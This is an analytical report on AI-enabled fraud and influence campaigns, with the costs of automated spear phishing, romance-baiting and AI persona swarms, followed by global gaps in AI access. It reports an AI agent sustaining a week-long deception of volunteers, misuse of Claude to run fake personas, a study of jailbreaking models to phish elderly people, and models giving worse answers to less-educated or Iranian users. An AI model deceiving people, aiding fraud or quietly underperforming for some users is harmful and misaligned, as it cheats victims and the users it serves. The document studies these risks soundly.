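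The best-measured example is phishing, in which an attacker impersonates a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link, reveal a password or pay. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person.

### The cost of writing to 10,000 people

Suppose a gang wants to research 10,000 people and send each a tailored email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) did this by hand for four people and took about 34 minutes per person, most of it on research. Their software did the same job for four cents per person. They allowed another cent to send each email and assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136, based on an industry estimate. For a gang in a low-wage country, they assumed labour costs of $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage.

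Spending 34 minutes on each of 10,000 people takes 5,667 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. Labour and sending cost about $31,100, so the gang needs 229 victims to break even (31,100 / 136). With the software, which costs $500, it needs four. The table also includes a faster worker, because an expert in a later trial spent only seven minutes on each person (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

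| Method | Cost for 10,000 people | Victims needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 34 minutes each | $31,100 | 229 (2.3%) |
| By hand, 7 minutes each | $6,500 | 48 (0.5%) |
| By model | $500 | 4 (0.04%) |
| By model, including $16,120 to build the software | $16,600 | 123 (1.2%) |

The number of victims is much harder to estimate, because trials measure clicks, and most people who click lose nothing. Heiding and colleagues had no figure for how many go on to pay, so they used the median conversion rate for legitimate online marketing, 2.35 per cent. If 54 per cent of recipients click, as in their own trial, the gang gets about 127 victims (10,000 × 0.54 × 0.0235). That is just enough to cover the software, including the cost of building it, but far too few to pay for the slow worker.

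The larger trial by Czybik and colleagues had lower click rates, about 10 per cent for a model's tailored emails and 24 per cent for an expert's. At those rates, the model's emails would yield 24 victims and the expert's 57. The software would then cover its running costs but not its development, and the fast worker would also make a small profit. The claim that only automation makes tailored fraud profitable therefore depends on how slow the manual work is. However, few experts would work for $5.47 an hour, and a gang can reuse the software on the next 10,000 people.

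### Whether research on each person gets more clicks

| Trial | Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Ordinary scam | 12% |
| | Written by human experts | 54% |
| | Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| | The same, with a person checking | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | Generic, by a person | 4.1% |
| | Generic, by a model | 3.7% |
| | Tailored by a model | About 10% |
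| | Tailored by an expert | 24.2% |

Heiding and colleagues recruited people around universities, telling them the study was about targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to the four groups. Participants gave their university and field. For the two AI groups, software built a profile of each person by searching the web for their projects, interests and colleagues, and a model used the profile to write an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 per cent.

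This trial is too small to show that AI now matches human experts at spear phishing, though people often cite it as proof. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, which invited students and academics to join research projects. It did as well as the individually researched emails, so the trial can't show that the individual research helped. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same trial, not a replication.

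Czybik and colleagues provide better evidence on tailoring. They worked with a German university that was running security training for its staff. Starting with only email addresses, their software looked up each person and used small open-weight models to write the emails for less than three cents each. The tailored emails got more than twice as many clicks as the generic ones.

The real gain from tailoring is probably smaller. The model could tailor emails only to people with public information online, and most recipients of generic emails seem to have had none. Among those who did, click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, compared with 6.3 to 12.7 per cent for tailored emails. Tailoring still helped, but it may not have doubled the click rate.

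The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so the emails mentioned fewer concrete details. A stronger model might avoid this. The researchers call the expert's 24 per cent an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but a model could outdo one researcher with seven minutes per person. The staff also knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful than usual.

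In a third trial, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked. The emails came from shared templates and involved no research on individuals, so the trial measures the effect of generic AI-written emails rather than personalisation. It also had no human-written emails for comparison.

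### Romance fraud and forced labour

Some frauds take weeks of conversation, unlike phishing, which takes one message. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run much of this fraud from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in fraud operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 staff, 87 per cent did the scripted work of finding targets and winning their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish their tone or draft replies tailored to each victim from that person's earlier messages.

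None of them reported a fully automated scam. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The calculation above does not apply to forced labour, because it includes workers' wages. Falling AI prices or police raids on the compounds could remove forced labour's cost advantage.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the workers' job. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, unaware that one was an AI agent with a memory of earlier chats. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten people (about 46 per cent) did so for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more.

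The comparison is limited because the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and each partner recommended a different app. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, and the syndicates assign the final stage, when they take the money, to their most skilled staff. The experiment does show that an AI can keep up a friendly deception for a week. Three commercial content filters flagged none of the conversations, because friendly messages look harmless individually.

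### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted complaints that mention AI separately in its figures for 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives the totals, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the investment figures.

| United States, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
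|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |

These are counts of what victims reported, not estimates of all fraud. A complaint that mentions AI does not establish that the criminal used it, although iTnews describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if people wrote every message. Victims probably more often fail to mention AI when it was used, because they cannot tell whether a model drafted an email. The FBI acknowledges that its count may be too low.

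The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, account for 71 per cent of AI-related losses but only 41 per cent of losses overall, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a victim loses.

The available totals for other frauds cover all cases. The FBI lists $929 million for romance and confidence fraud, $798 million for criminals posing as government officials, and $3 billion for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. The romance figure probably leaves out much romance-baiting, because a victim who loses money on a fake trading site may report the loss as an investment scam.

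Developers' threat reports describe methods of misuse well but do not establish its total extent. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks, a count that includes hacking and propaganda as well as fraud. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped romance scammers write to their victims. Neither figure measures how many people lost money. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that criminal misuse of AI is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

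### Influence campaigns that used generative models

Propagandists have used generative models mainly to produce more text in more languages. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write comments and articles, translate them or fix code. On a six-step scale of reach, none got past the second step, meaning they posted on several platforms but did not spread among real communities. A Russian-linked news site, DCWeekly, used a model to publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues (2025) found that readers considered these articles about as credible as the site's earlier ones.

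Neither case involved tailoring to individuals, and neither did the best-known American example. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received the same phone call, in which a cloned version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

A campaign that Anthropic described in 2025 came closer. A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake personas for several clients and had Claude decide when each should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, although none of their posts went viral. Their replies addressed what individuals had written, but Anthropic did not report that the operator kept profiles of these people or that anyone changed their mind.

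In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system that would profile individuals and run personas tailored to them. The documents mentioned profiles of members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed the researchers' account, and there was no evidence that it had used the system on Americans.

AI developers reported most of these cases after catching their own customers misusing their models. These reports would not include campaigns that escaped notice or that used open-weight models on the operators' own computers, so they may understate what the best operators achieve.

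In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI swarms are a more capable successor to older bots, which are easy to find because they repeat themselves. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate with one another and adjust to how people respond. A swarm could join a local parents' group as a dozen different people, talk about school meals for months, and then use all of those identities to raise doubts about the same candidate.

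False consensus is a greater danger here than any single argument, because people judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think. The article is a forecast and describes the outcome as unsettled. The 2025 campaign had the personas and some of the coordination, but there is no documented case of a swarm changing public opinion.

### The sceptical argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Two of them, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, extended the argument to elections after the predicted wave of AI deception failed to upset those of 2024. Their case rests on four premises:

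1. Persuasive falsehoods were never scarce, so making more of them changes little.
2. Content has no effect unless people see it, and a model lowers the cost of writing a message but not of getting it seen.
3. Most people see very little misinformation, because they get their news from a few mainstream sources.
4. People who do see political messages seldom change their votes.

The premise that misleading material was already plentiful is convincing for public posts. Photo editing has been available for decades, yet propagandists still do well with an old picture and a false caption, and those who want such material can easily find it. But the premise hardly applies to individual conversation, which was scarce because no campaign could provide a patient, well-informed volunteer for every voter.

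Simon and Altay call the second premise "the main bottleneck", and the reach of the known campaigns supports their view. The swarm warning partly answers this, since agents that belong to a community already have an audience there. But they would need months to earn that audience, and would reach only a few hundred readers in each group.

Simon and colleagues calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news before people read more misinformation than reliable news. The calculation depends on misinformation being a small share of what people read, but they acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news organisations. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) discuss the risks for Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, and whether misinformation is as rare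 there needs separate testing. The calculation also covers only false content, while an AI swarm could influence people with true stories and invented supporters.

The fourth has the best evidence. Simon and Altay cite 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, whose average effect on voters' choices was zero. A separate campaign showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and barely affected turnout. Conversations with AI have moved opinions much further in experiments, as the large British study found. But the researchers paid people to take part and mostly asked about policies, on which opinions are easier to change than on candidates.

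Fitting a political message to a person's profile adds little to its persuasive effect on average, so personalisation does not justify alarm about AI's political influence. Campaigns have also been slow to try personalisation. According to a review that Simon and Altay cite, most Democratic campaign teams in 2024 used AI for tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts.

### Whether private conversation avoids the bottleneck

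The best reply to the sceptics is that someone in a private conversation with an assistant or an online friend is already paying attention, so a message there does not have to compete in a crowded feed. In 2023, Simon and colleagues set aside the idea that chatbots could befriend people and then feed them misinformation, calling it entirely speculative. The week-long texting experiment has since made the befriending part believable.

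The reply works best for a company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users, because it has no distribution problem. Simon and Altay answer that no AI company has offered political parties access to its users, that many countries would forbid it, and that users would probably resent it. Those are good reasons to expect companies to show restraint, but they would still be capable of offering that access.

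An outsider who relies on private conversation is still limited by how many strangers answer. Romance scammers send huge numbers of opening messages and drop most of the people who respond. This approach suits fraud much better than politics. In the example above, a fraudster using software breaks even with four victims in 10,000, while a candidate who wins over four voters in 10,000 gains almost nothing.

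Suppose a campaign's chatbots write to a million voters, 2 per cent of them get into a real conversation, and one in ten of those, or 2,000 people, switches sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points if all one million vote. At these rates, which are invented and probably generous, such a campaign could decide a very close election but few others.

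A field experiment could replace the invented rates with measured ones. Researchers would randomly choose which voters an openly labelled AI contacts, then measure opinions and turnout weeks later among everyone contacted, including those who never replied. Existing experiments mostly leave out people who would not reply, because their participants have agreed to talk. If few people reply, or the effect vanishes in the full sample, the sceptics are right about outsiders. A lasting shift of even half a point across the full sample would be strong evidence against their view.

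Such an experiment would not test swarms or deception, since the AI would identify itself. Platforms hold the most useful evidence on both. They could publish how many real people each network of fake accounts talked to, for how long, and whether anyone answered more than once, none of which can be learned from a count of deleted accounts.

### Defences that do not depend on the model

Convincing fraudulent emails are hard to filter by wording because they read like legitimate ones. The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. A language model can do better. In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones, but the trial included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how often the model would block them in practice.

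Other defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, because they act on the payment or the sender's identity. One of the older volunteers in California, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Payment delays give banks and customers time to reconsider. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they reasonably suspect fraud. A delay helps most against an invented emergency, such as a call in a grandchild's cloned voice, and less against romance-baiting, where the victim has trusted the scammer for months and may insist on paying. A warning from outside may work better in those cases. Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* mentions an FBI programme that looks for victims of cryptocurrency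 investment fraud and tells them what is happening.

Account checks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. British banks introduced them in 2020, and an EU law has required them in the euro area since October 2025. They flag a criminal who poses as a known supplier while using an account in another name, but they don't help if the victim knowingly pays a stranger.

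A call-back check means ending the conversation and ringing the person on a number already on file. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues, and learned of the fraud only when he later contacted head office. A call-back check before the transfer would probably have prevented the fraud, however good the fake was. Any firm can afford to require this check when a supplier changes its bank details.

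When an attack costs so little, these defences limit the damage more than they deter. If banks stop half of all fraudulent payments, victims lose half as much, but the gang with the software carries on because its break-even point only rises from four victims in 10,000 to eight. Raising the cost of each attempt would deter it more. If contacting each person required a verified account costing $1, the gang would need 78 victims in 10,000. However, criminals spread that cost by using one account for many targets, and Gressel and colleagues found compounds paying $70 to $100 per profile for identity documents. Verification therefore works only when combined with limits on how many strangers a new account can contact.

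Verified accounts would also make a swarm more expensive to run, and they are one of the few measures here that help against political manipulation, where there is no payment for a bank to delay. But they would expose dissidents and others who have good reasons to write under a false name. Limiting how many messages new accounts can send to strangers avoids most of that problem, because anonymous critics seldom need to message large numbers of people privately each day.

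## Who can use generative AI, and who cannot

The low running costs that help a fraudster write to 10,000 strangers could also bring a tutor or a legal adviser to people who have never been able to pay for one, but they do not remove every obstacle to access. For example, a midwife in rural Malawi who wants help with the leaflet that came with a drug may have no mobile signal in her village. If she has a signal, the service may cost too much, or the company may not offer it in her country. If she gets an answer, she may have no practice in telling a good one from a bad one. The model may also write poor Chichewa, her first language, and she has no way to get that changed.

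The term "lack of access" covers several separate gaps. People may lack a connection or device, the money or permission to use generative AI, the skill or habit of using it, or control over how the system is shaped. Closing one gap often does nothing for the others, as when someone is offered a free subscription but has no internet connection.

### How many people use it

The widest estimates come from Microsoft, whose *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts as a user anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives the figures for the following quarter, when the worldwide share reached 18.8 per cent. In the table, the Global North means rich industrial countries, and the Global South mostly poorer ones, including most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

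| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 pp | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 pp | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 pp | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 pp | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, and in the latest quarter use grew by about 5 per cent in both groups. If both kept growing at the same rate, the gap in percentage points would keep widening for years before the North ran out of new users. The table is therefore consistent both with the South falling behind and with it following the North's path a few years later.

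The averages hide large differences between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that use is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Yet IT-Online reports 23.1 per cent for South Africa in early 2026, which ranked it 46th of 147 economies, two places above Japan. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st with 31.3 per cent. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* found that use also varies between American states and counties.

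These estimates are based on data from Microsoft's own products, not on a survey. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft scales up anonymous usage data to account for other devices, including phones. The estimates must depend more on those adjustments where few people own a Windows computer, as in many poor countries. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

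The overall estimate of 18.8 per cent may be too low. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so it implies roughly one billion users. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion weekly users by the end of August. Some of those users are outside that age range, and some people have two accounts, but other chatbots also have many users. The comparisons between countries are probably more reliable than the totals.

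Anthropic's Economic Index instead measures Claude use per head. In its September 2025 edition, Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, India about 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. These differences are much larger than those in Microsoft's figures, partly because the index counts conversations rather than people, so a programmer who uses Claude all day counts as much as dozens of occasional users. Claude is also popular with programmers, and its users are not representative of any country's population.

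### Connection and devices

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23 per cent in low-income ones. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* applies a stricter test than internet access and concludes that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

If the South had the North's internet access and its people online used AI at the same rate as now, the gap in AI use would shrink by a little under half. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1 per cent in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives 30.5 per cent in the North (27.5 / 90.1) and 23.4 per cent in the South (15.4 / 65.7). With the North's level of access, 21.1 per cent of the South's population would use AI, which would close 5.7 of the 12.1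 points.

Even that is probably an overestimate, because people who are offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those who are connected, and would use AI less. The figures are also not independent, since Microsoft uses internet access to calculate the number of AI users. Still, the calculation suggests that a good part of the gap is among people who are already online.

An internet connection is less useful on a poor device, because long documents are hard to handle on a small screen and a phone with little storage may not run the app. Disabled people often have less access to a suitable device. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 62 per cent of disabled Americans owned a computer, compared with 81 per cent of other adults. But AI can also make a device far more useful to them, as when the app Be My Eyes used GPT-4 to describe photographs to blind people. Microsoft's estimates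 are not broken down by disability, so it is not possible to tell from them which effect is larger.

### What a subscription costs

Many of the best-known chatbots charge about $20 a month for their standard paid plan. The next table compares that price with national income per head in three countries, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Country | Income per head, per month | $20 plan | $8 plan |
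|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Brazil | $830 | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Malawi | $50 | 40% | 16% |

A subscription that took the same share of average income in Malawi as in the United States would cost 14 cents. Average incomes make the subscription look more affordable than it is, because a few high incomes raise the average above what most people receive. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the phone and data.

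Companies can charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025, OpenAI launched its Go plan in India at 399 rupees (then about $4.50), around 2 per cent of average income there. Three months later it began offering new Indian users a free year. The price of software can fall far because serving one more person costs little, but it can't fall to nothing, since every answer uses computing power.

Paying users also get some features earlier, as they did with ChatGPT's background memory. A delay of a few months matters little to someone planning a holiday, but more to a small business whose competitor already has the feature, especially if every new feature arrives with a similar delay.

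### Permission

Some people could pay for a chatbot but face restrictions on using it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, Russia or Iran, and many employers forbid staff to put work documents into a chatbot.

Developers also restrict some models to organisations they have approved. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected companies and maintainers of important software. The restriction was sound, because the same skill would help criminals and every extra user makes misuse more likely. But whoever chooses the partners also chooses whose systems get repaired first. A large bank on the list can use the model to search its own software for flaws, while a small bank in Lusaka has to wait. The small bank benefits when partners fix widely shared programs, but no partner is checking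 the software that the small bank wrote itself.

Access would be fairer if the criteria for approval were public and places were reserved for hospitals, small utilities and banks in poorer countries, with a trusted intermediary to run the model for those that lack the staff. This would give more people access, but far fewer than a public release would.

### Skill and habit

Men took up generative AI faster than women. Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women were about 20 per cent less likely to use it. They estimated that women made up 42 per cent of visitors to ChatGPT's website between late 2022 and May 2024. Opportunity alone did not explain the gap, because women in Kenya were still less likely to use the technology when the researchers offered it to men and women alike.

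The gender gap in user numbers has since closed on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at OpenAI, sorted users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. The share with feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. The method leaves out names it cannot classify and covers only one product. A worldwide total could also hide gaps in countries where far fewer women than men own a phone. The earlier finding is therefore out of date for ChatGPT as a whole, but may still hold for other tools, for particular countries and for how intensively people use AI at work.

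Age and education divided people more sharply. In a Pew survey of American adults in early 2025, 58 per cent of those under 30 said they had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Among people with postgraduate degrees the figure was 52 per cent, compared with 18 per cent among those who had not gone beyond high school. All of these figures will have risen since. Microsoft's estimates stop at age 64, so they cannot be used to update the comparison for older people.

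Most of these figures count anyone who has used a chatbot even once, so they don't distinguish somebody who asks one question a month from somebody who has reorganised her working day around an assistant. The regular user knows when to supply more background, when to distrust an answer and which tasks to do herself, and she learned most of this by practice. Microsoft puts basic digital skills at 70.1 per cent in the North and 48.2 per cent in the South, but those skills concern computers in general, and many people who have them have never learned to check a fluent, confidently worded answer.

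### Control over how the system is shaped

A person can use a system every day and have no say in how it behaves. Kirk and colleagues point out that few people supplied the ratings that shaped some early language models. In one OpenAI project, five contractors provided half the data, and in one at Anthropic, about 20 workers provided 80 per cent. Most raters in this kind of work lived in the United States. Those projects date from 2021 and 2022, and the numbers have surely changed since, but users still don't choose the raters.

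This gap is easiest to see in language. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text online, even after allowing for income and internet access. Chichewa speakers depend on a company deciding that their language is worth the expense, which English speakers rarely have to think about.

Personalisation could give such users more influence, since each could adjust the model for herself. Kirk and colleagues see this as a benefit, for instance to people who mix two languages in a sentence or who need information in an unusual form. But they also see the work as unequal, because the worse the default suits someone, the more correcting she has to do, unpaid and partly for the company's benefit, while a user whom the default already suits gets a good answer without effort.

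### Whether the gap feeds itself

The gaps described so far would exist with any useful technology. Personalisation might add a feedback loop, in which a system improves as it learns about its user, the improvement gives the user more reason to use it, and more use lets it learn more. Early and heavy users would then gain a growing advantage over everyone else, even if everyone paid the same price.

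How far heavy users of a personalised assistant get ahead of light users depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data levels off. Suppose personalisation can add up to 5 points to an assistant's value, and has added 5n / (n + 20) points after n conversations. One person has 200 conversations a month and another has ten. After the first month, the heavy user has gained 4.5 points and the light user 1.7, a gap of 2.8. After a year, they have gained 5.0 and 4.3, and the gap has shrunk to 0.7. These numbers are invented, but with any benefit that levels off, light users eventually get most of it, though later than heavy users.

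The outlook is worse for people who can't or won't let the system learn about them. In the example they stay at zero, so their disadvantage grows to the full 5 points and stays there. Two sisters who share a phone and an account give the assistant one muddled profile. A woman whose husband reads her messages has good reason to keep memory off, and so does an activist who fears the police. Kirk and colleagues call this conflict a privacy-personalisation paradox, because people get the benefits of tailoring only if they hand over their information.

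The 2023 argument for unequal benefits was based on experience with earlier technology, not on measurements. Later results on personalisation give only indirect evidence, and much of it suggests that the feedback loop between use and benefit is weak. Reward models needed only a few dozen ranked answers to fit a new user, which implies that the benefit of more data levels off early. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, researchers found no effect of memory on how useful people thought the chatbot was. In tests, a user profile made models leave out useful suggestions and agree too readily, so a person without a profile may sometimes get better advice.

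That evidence is about taste and conversation. Memory could matter far more in long projects, where an assistant that knows a company's files and past decisions saves its user from explaining them again. The loop may therefore be stronger for organisations than for individuals, because a firm with tidy records can give the system much more information than a market trader who keeps her accounts in her head.

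A direct test would randomly switch memory on or off for new users, both heavy and light, and compare how well they complete the same real tasks over several months. If memory helped heavy users more and the difference kept growing, the loop would be real. If it helped both groups equally after a few weeks, the main concern would still be the ordinary gaps in price, skill and connection.

### The case that AI narrows gaps

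Free versions of chatbots already reach people who have never paid for software. Chatterji and colleagues found that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower base. Open-weight models also limit prices, because any company can run them and compete. In the memory experiment described earlier, a question cost about $0.0013, so 300 questions a month would cost 39 cents. That is still 0.8 per cent of average income in Malawi, but far below 40 per cent. A cheap model will not match the best one, but it is often good enough to translate a letter or explain a form, which is help many people need.

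The most encouraging evidence comes from workplaces. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved by about 30 per cent, while the best hardly gained. The tool had learned from successful conversations, so it passed on to beginners some of what the best agents already knew.

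A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their revenue and profits, but these rose by about 15 per cent for businesses that had been doing well and fell by about 8 per cent for those that had been doing badly.

The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on how much judgement the job leaves to the user. A support agent receives a suggested reply to a complaint and can see at once whether it fits. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask, which of several plausible ideas suits her shop, and whether she can afford to try it. A general-purpose assistant is closer to the Kenyan adviser than to the support tool, so the workplace results give little reason to expect it to reduce inequality by itself.

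Kirk and colleagues give another reason to doubt that more use means progress. If AI advice is cheaper than a doctor or lawyer but also worse, poor people may come to rely on it while richer people keep the human expert. Usage figures would then show the gap closing even as the difference in the quality of service grew. For the midwife in Malawi, however, the comparison that matters is with the help she can get now. If the nearest pharmacist is a day's journey away, a fairly good answer is a clear improvement, as long as her clinic doesn't use it as a reason never to hire a pharmacist.

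### Remedies, and which gap each one closes

Subsidised access helps people who are online but put off by the price. In India, for example, ChatGPT Go was offered free for a year on a large scale, and telecom companies have bundled rival assistants with phone plans. Such offers also win customers and data for the companies, and they can end at any time. The earliest free years ran out in November 2026. If most users leave when the 399-rupee charge returns, price was a barrier and a public subsidy might be worth its cost. If they were hardly using the paid features, it would be better to spend the money on something else.

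Public computing means a government buys or rents chips and lets researchers and small firms use them cheaply. By late 2025, India's programme offered more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees an hour. Few ordinary users will notice this directly, but it gives institutions such as universities more control over which models get built, since they can build or adapt one that no company would pay for. Fine-tuning is cheap, though, so computing is often not the largest cost of adapting a model. A team working on a small language is more likely to run short of good text and recordings, and of speakers with time to check the results, so the chips may sit idle if a programme pays for nothing else.

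Better models for small languages can raise use quickly where the other conditions are in place. Microsoft credits part of the recent growth in AI use in Japan to models' improved Japanese. On a common test of knowledge, the gap between models' English and Japanese scores fell from 20 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to nine with GPT-4o. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. The share of people using AI in Japan was 34 per cent higher in early 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The timing is consistent with Microsoft's explanation, but new image tools and government policies arrived in the same period, and Microsoft did not separate their effects.

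Japan was also rich and well connected, so language may have been the main thing holding it back. Malawi faces further obstacles, and developers have less reason to compete over Chichewa. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, of which only Swahili and Yoruba are native to sub-Saharan Africa, so a model could lose its ability in Chichewa without its score falling. Adding small languages to the standard tests would cost little and would at least make neglect visible. There are signs of demand. In Laos, which Microsoft also describes as held back by language, the share of users grew by 31 per cent over the same period as Japan's.

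The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that poorer countries adapt affordable "small AI" to particular tasks and local languages and leave the largest models to others. A small model that explains drug leaflets in Chichewa could run cheaply, perhaps even on a phone without a signal, and its makers could check it thoroughly because it does only one thing. But it would not answer the midwife's other questions. "Small" could also become a euphemism for inferior, so countries should compare small and large models by how well they do the job.

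Training has some of the best evidence behind it. De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided secondary pupils through English exercises with a chatbot. The pupils finished 0.31 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, and 0.23 ahead on English alone, which is a large gain for six weeks. Girls and pupils who started with better marks benefited most, so the programme narrowed the gap between girls and boys but widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional teaching. Adding a group with the same teachers and hours but no chatbot would show how much the AI contributed.

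The programme worked in classrooms that had devices, electricity and an internet connection, so governments that want to copy it will have to pay for those first. About two-thirds of people in the South are already online. For them, language support and training look more promising than another discount, because most already have access to free chatbots but fewer than a quarter use one.

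## Answers whose quality depends on who asks

A midwife who finally has a connection and a subscription may still get a worse answer than a doctor in London who pays for the same assistant. Personalisation is meant to produce some differences between answers. A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue should get a simpler explanation than a physics student. But the assistant should not leave out a drug's maximum dose because the midwife writes imperfect English.

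One way to separate fitting differences from unfair ones is to ask whether a user who saw both answers would choose the one she got. The ten-year-old probably would, but the midwife would not. The test needs two exceptions. First, some people would choose flattery over the truth, but the facts have to be right whatever the user prefers. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, likewise hold that wording and difficulty may vary with the asker but the facts should not. Second, a poisoner would choose the fuller answer, but a refusal can be fair if the request itself is dangerous.

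Users normally see only one answer, so researchers have to compare answers for them. They send a model the same question repeatedly and change only the information they give it about the person asking.

### Describing the user to the model

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice. They put a short description of the user before each question. In one experiment, they varied the user's schooling and country but kept the hobbies the same and the wording nearly the same.

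| User described to Claude 3 Opus | Science questions correct | Misconception questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| American, little education | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| Iranian, little education | 69.3% | 66.2% |

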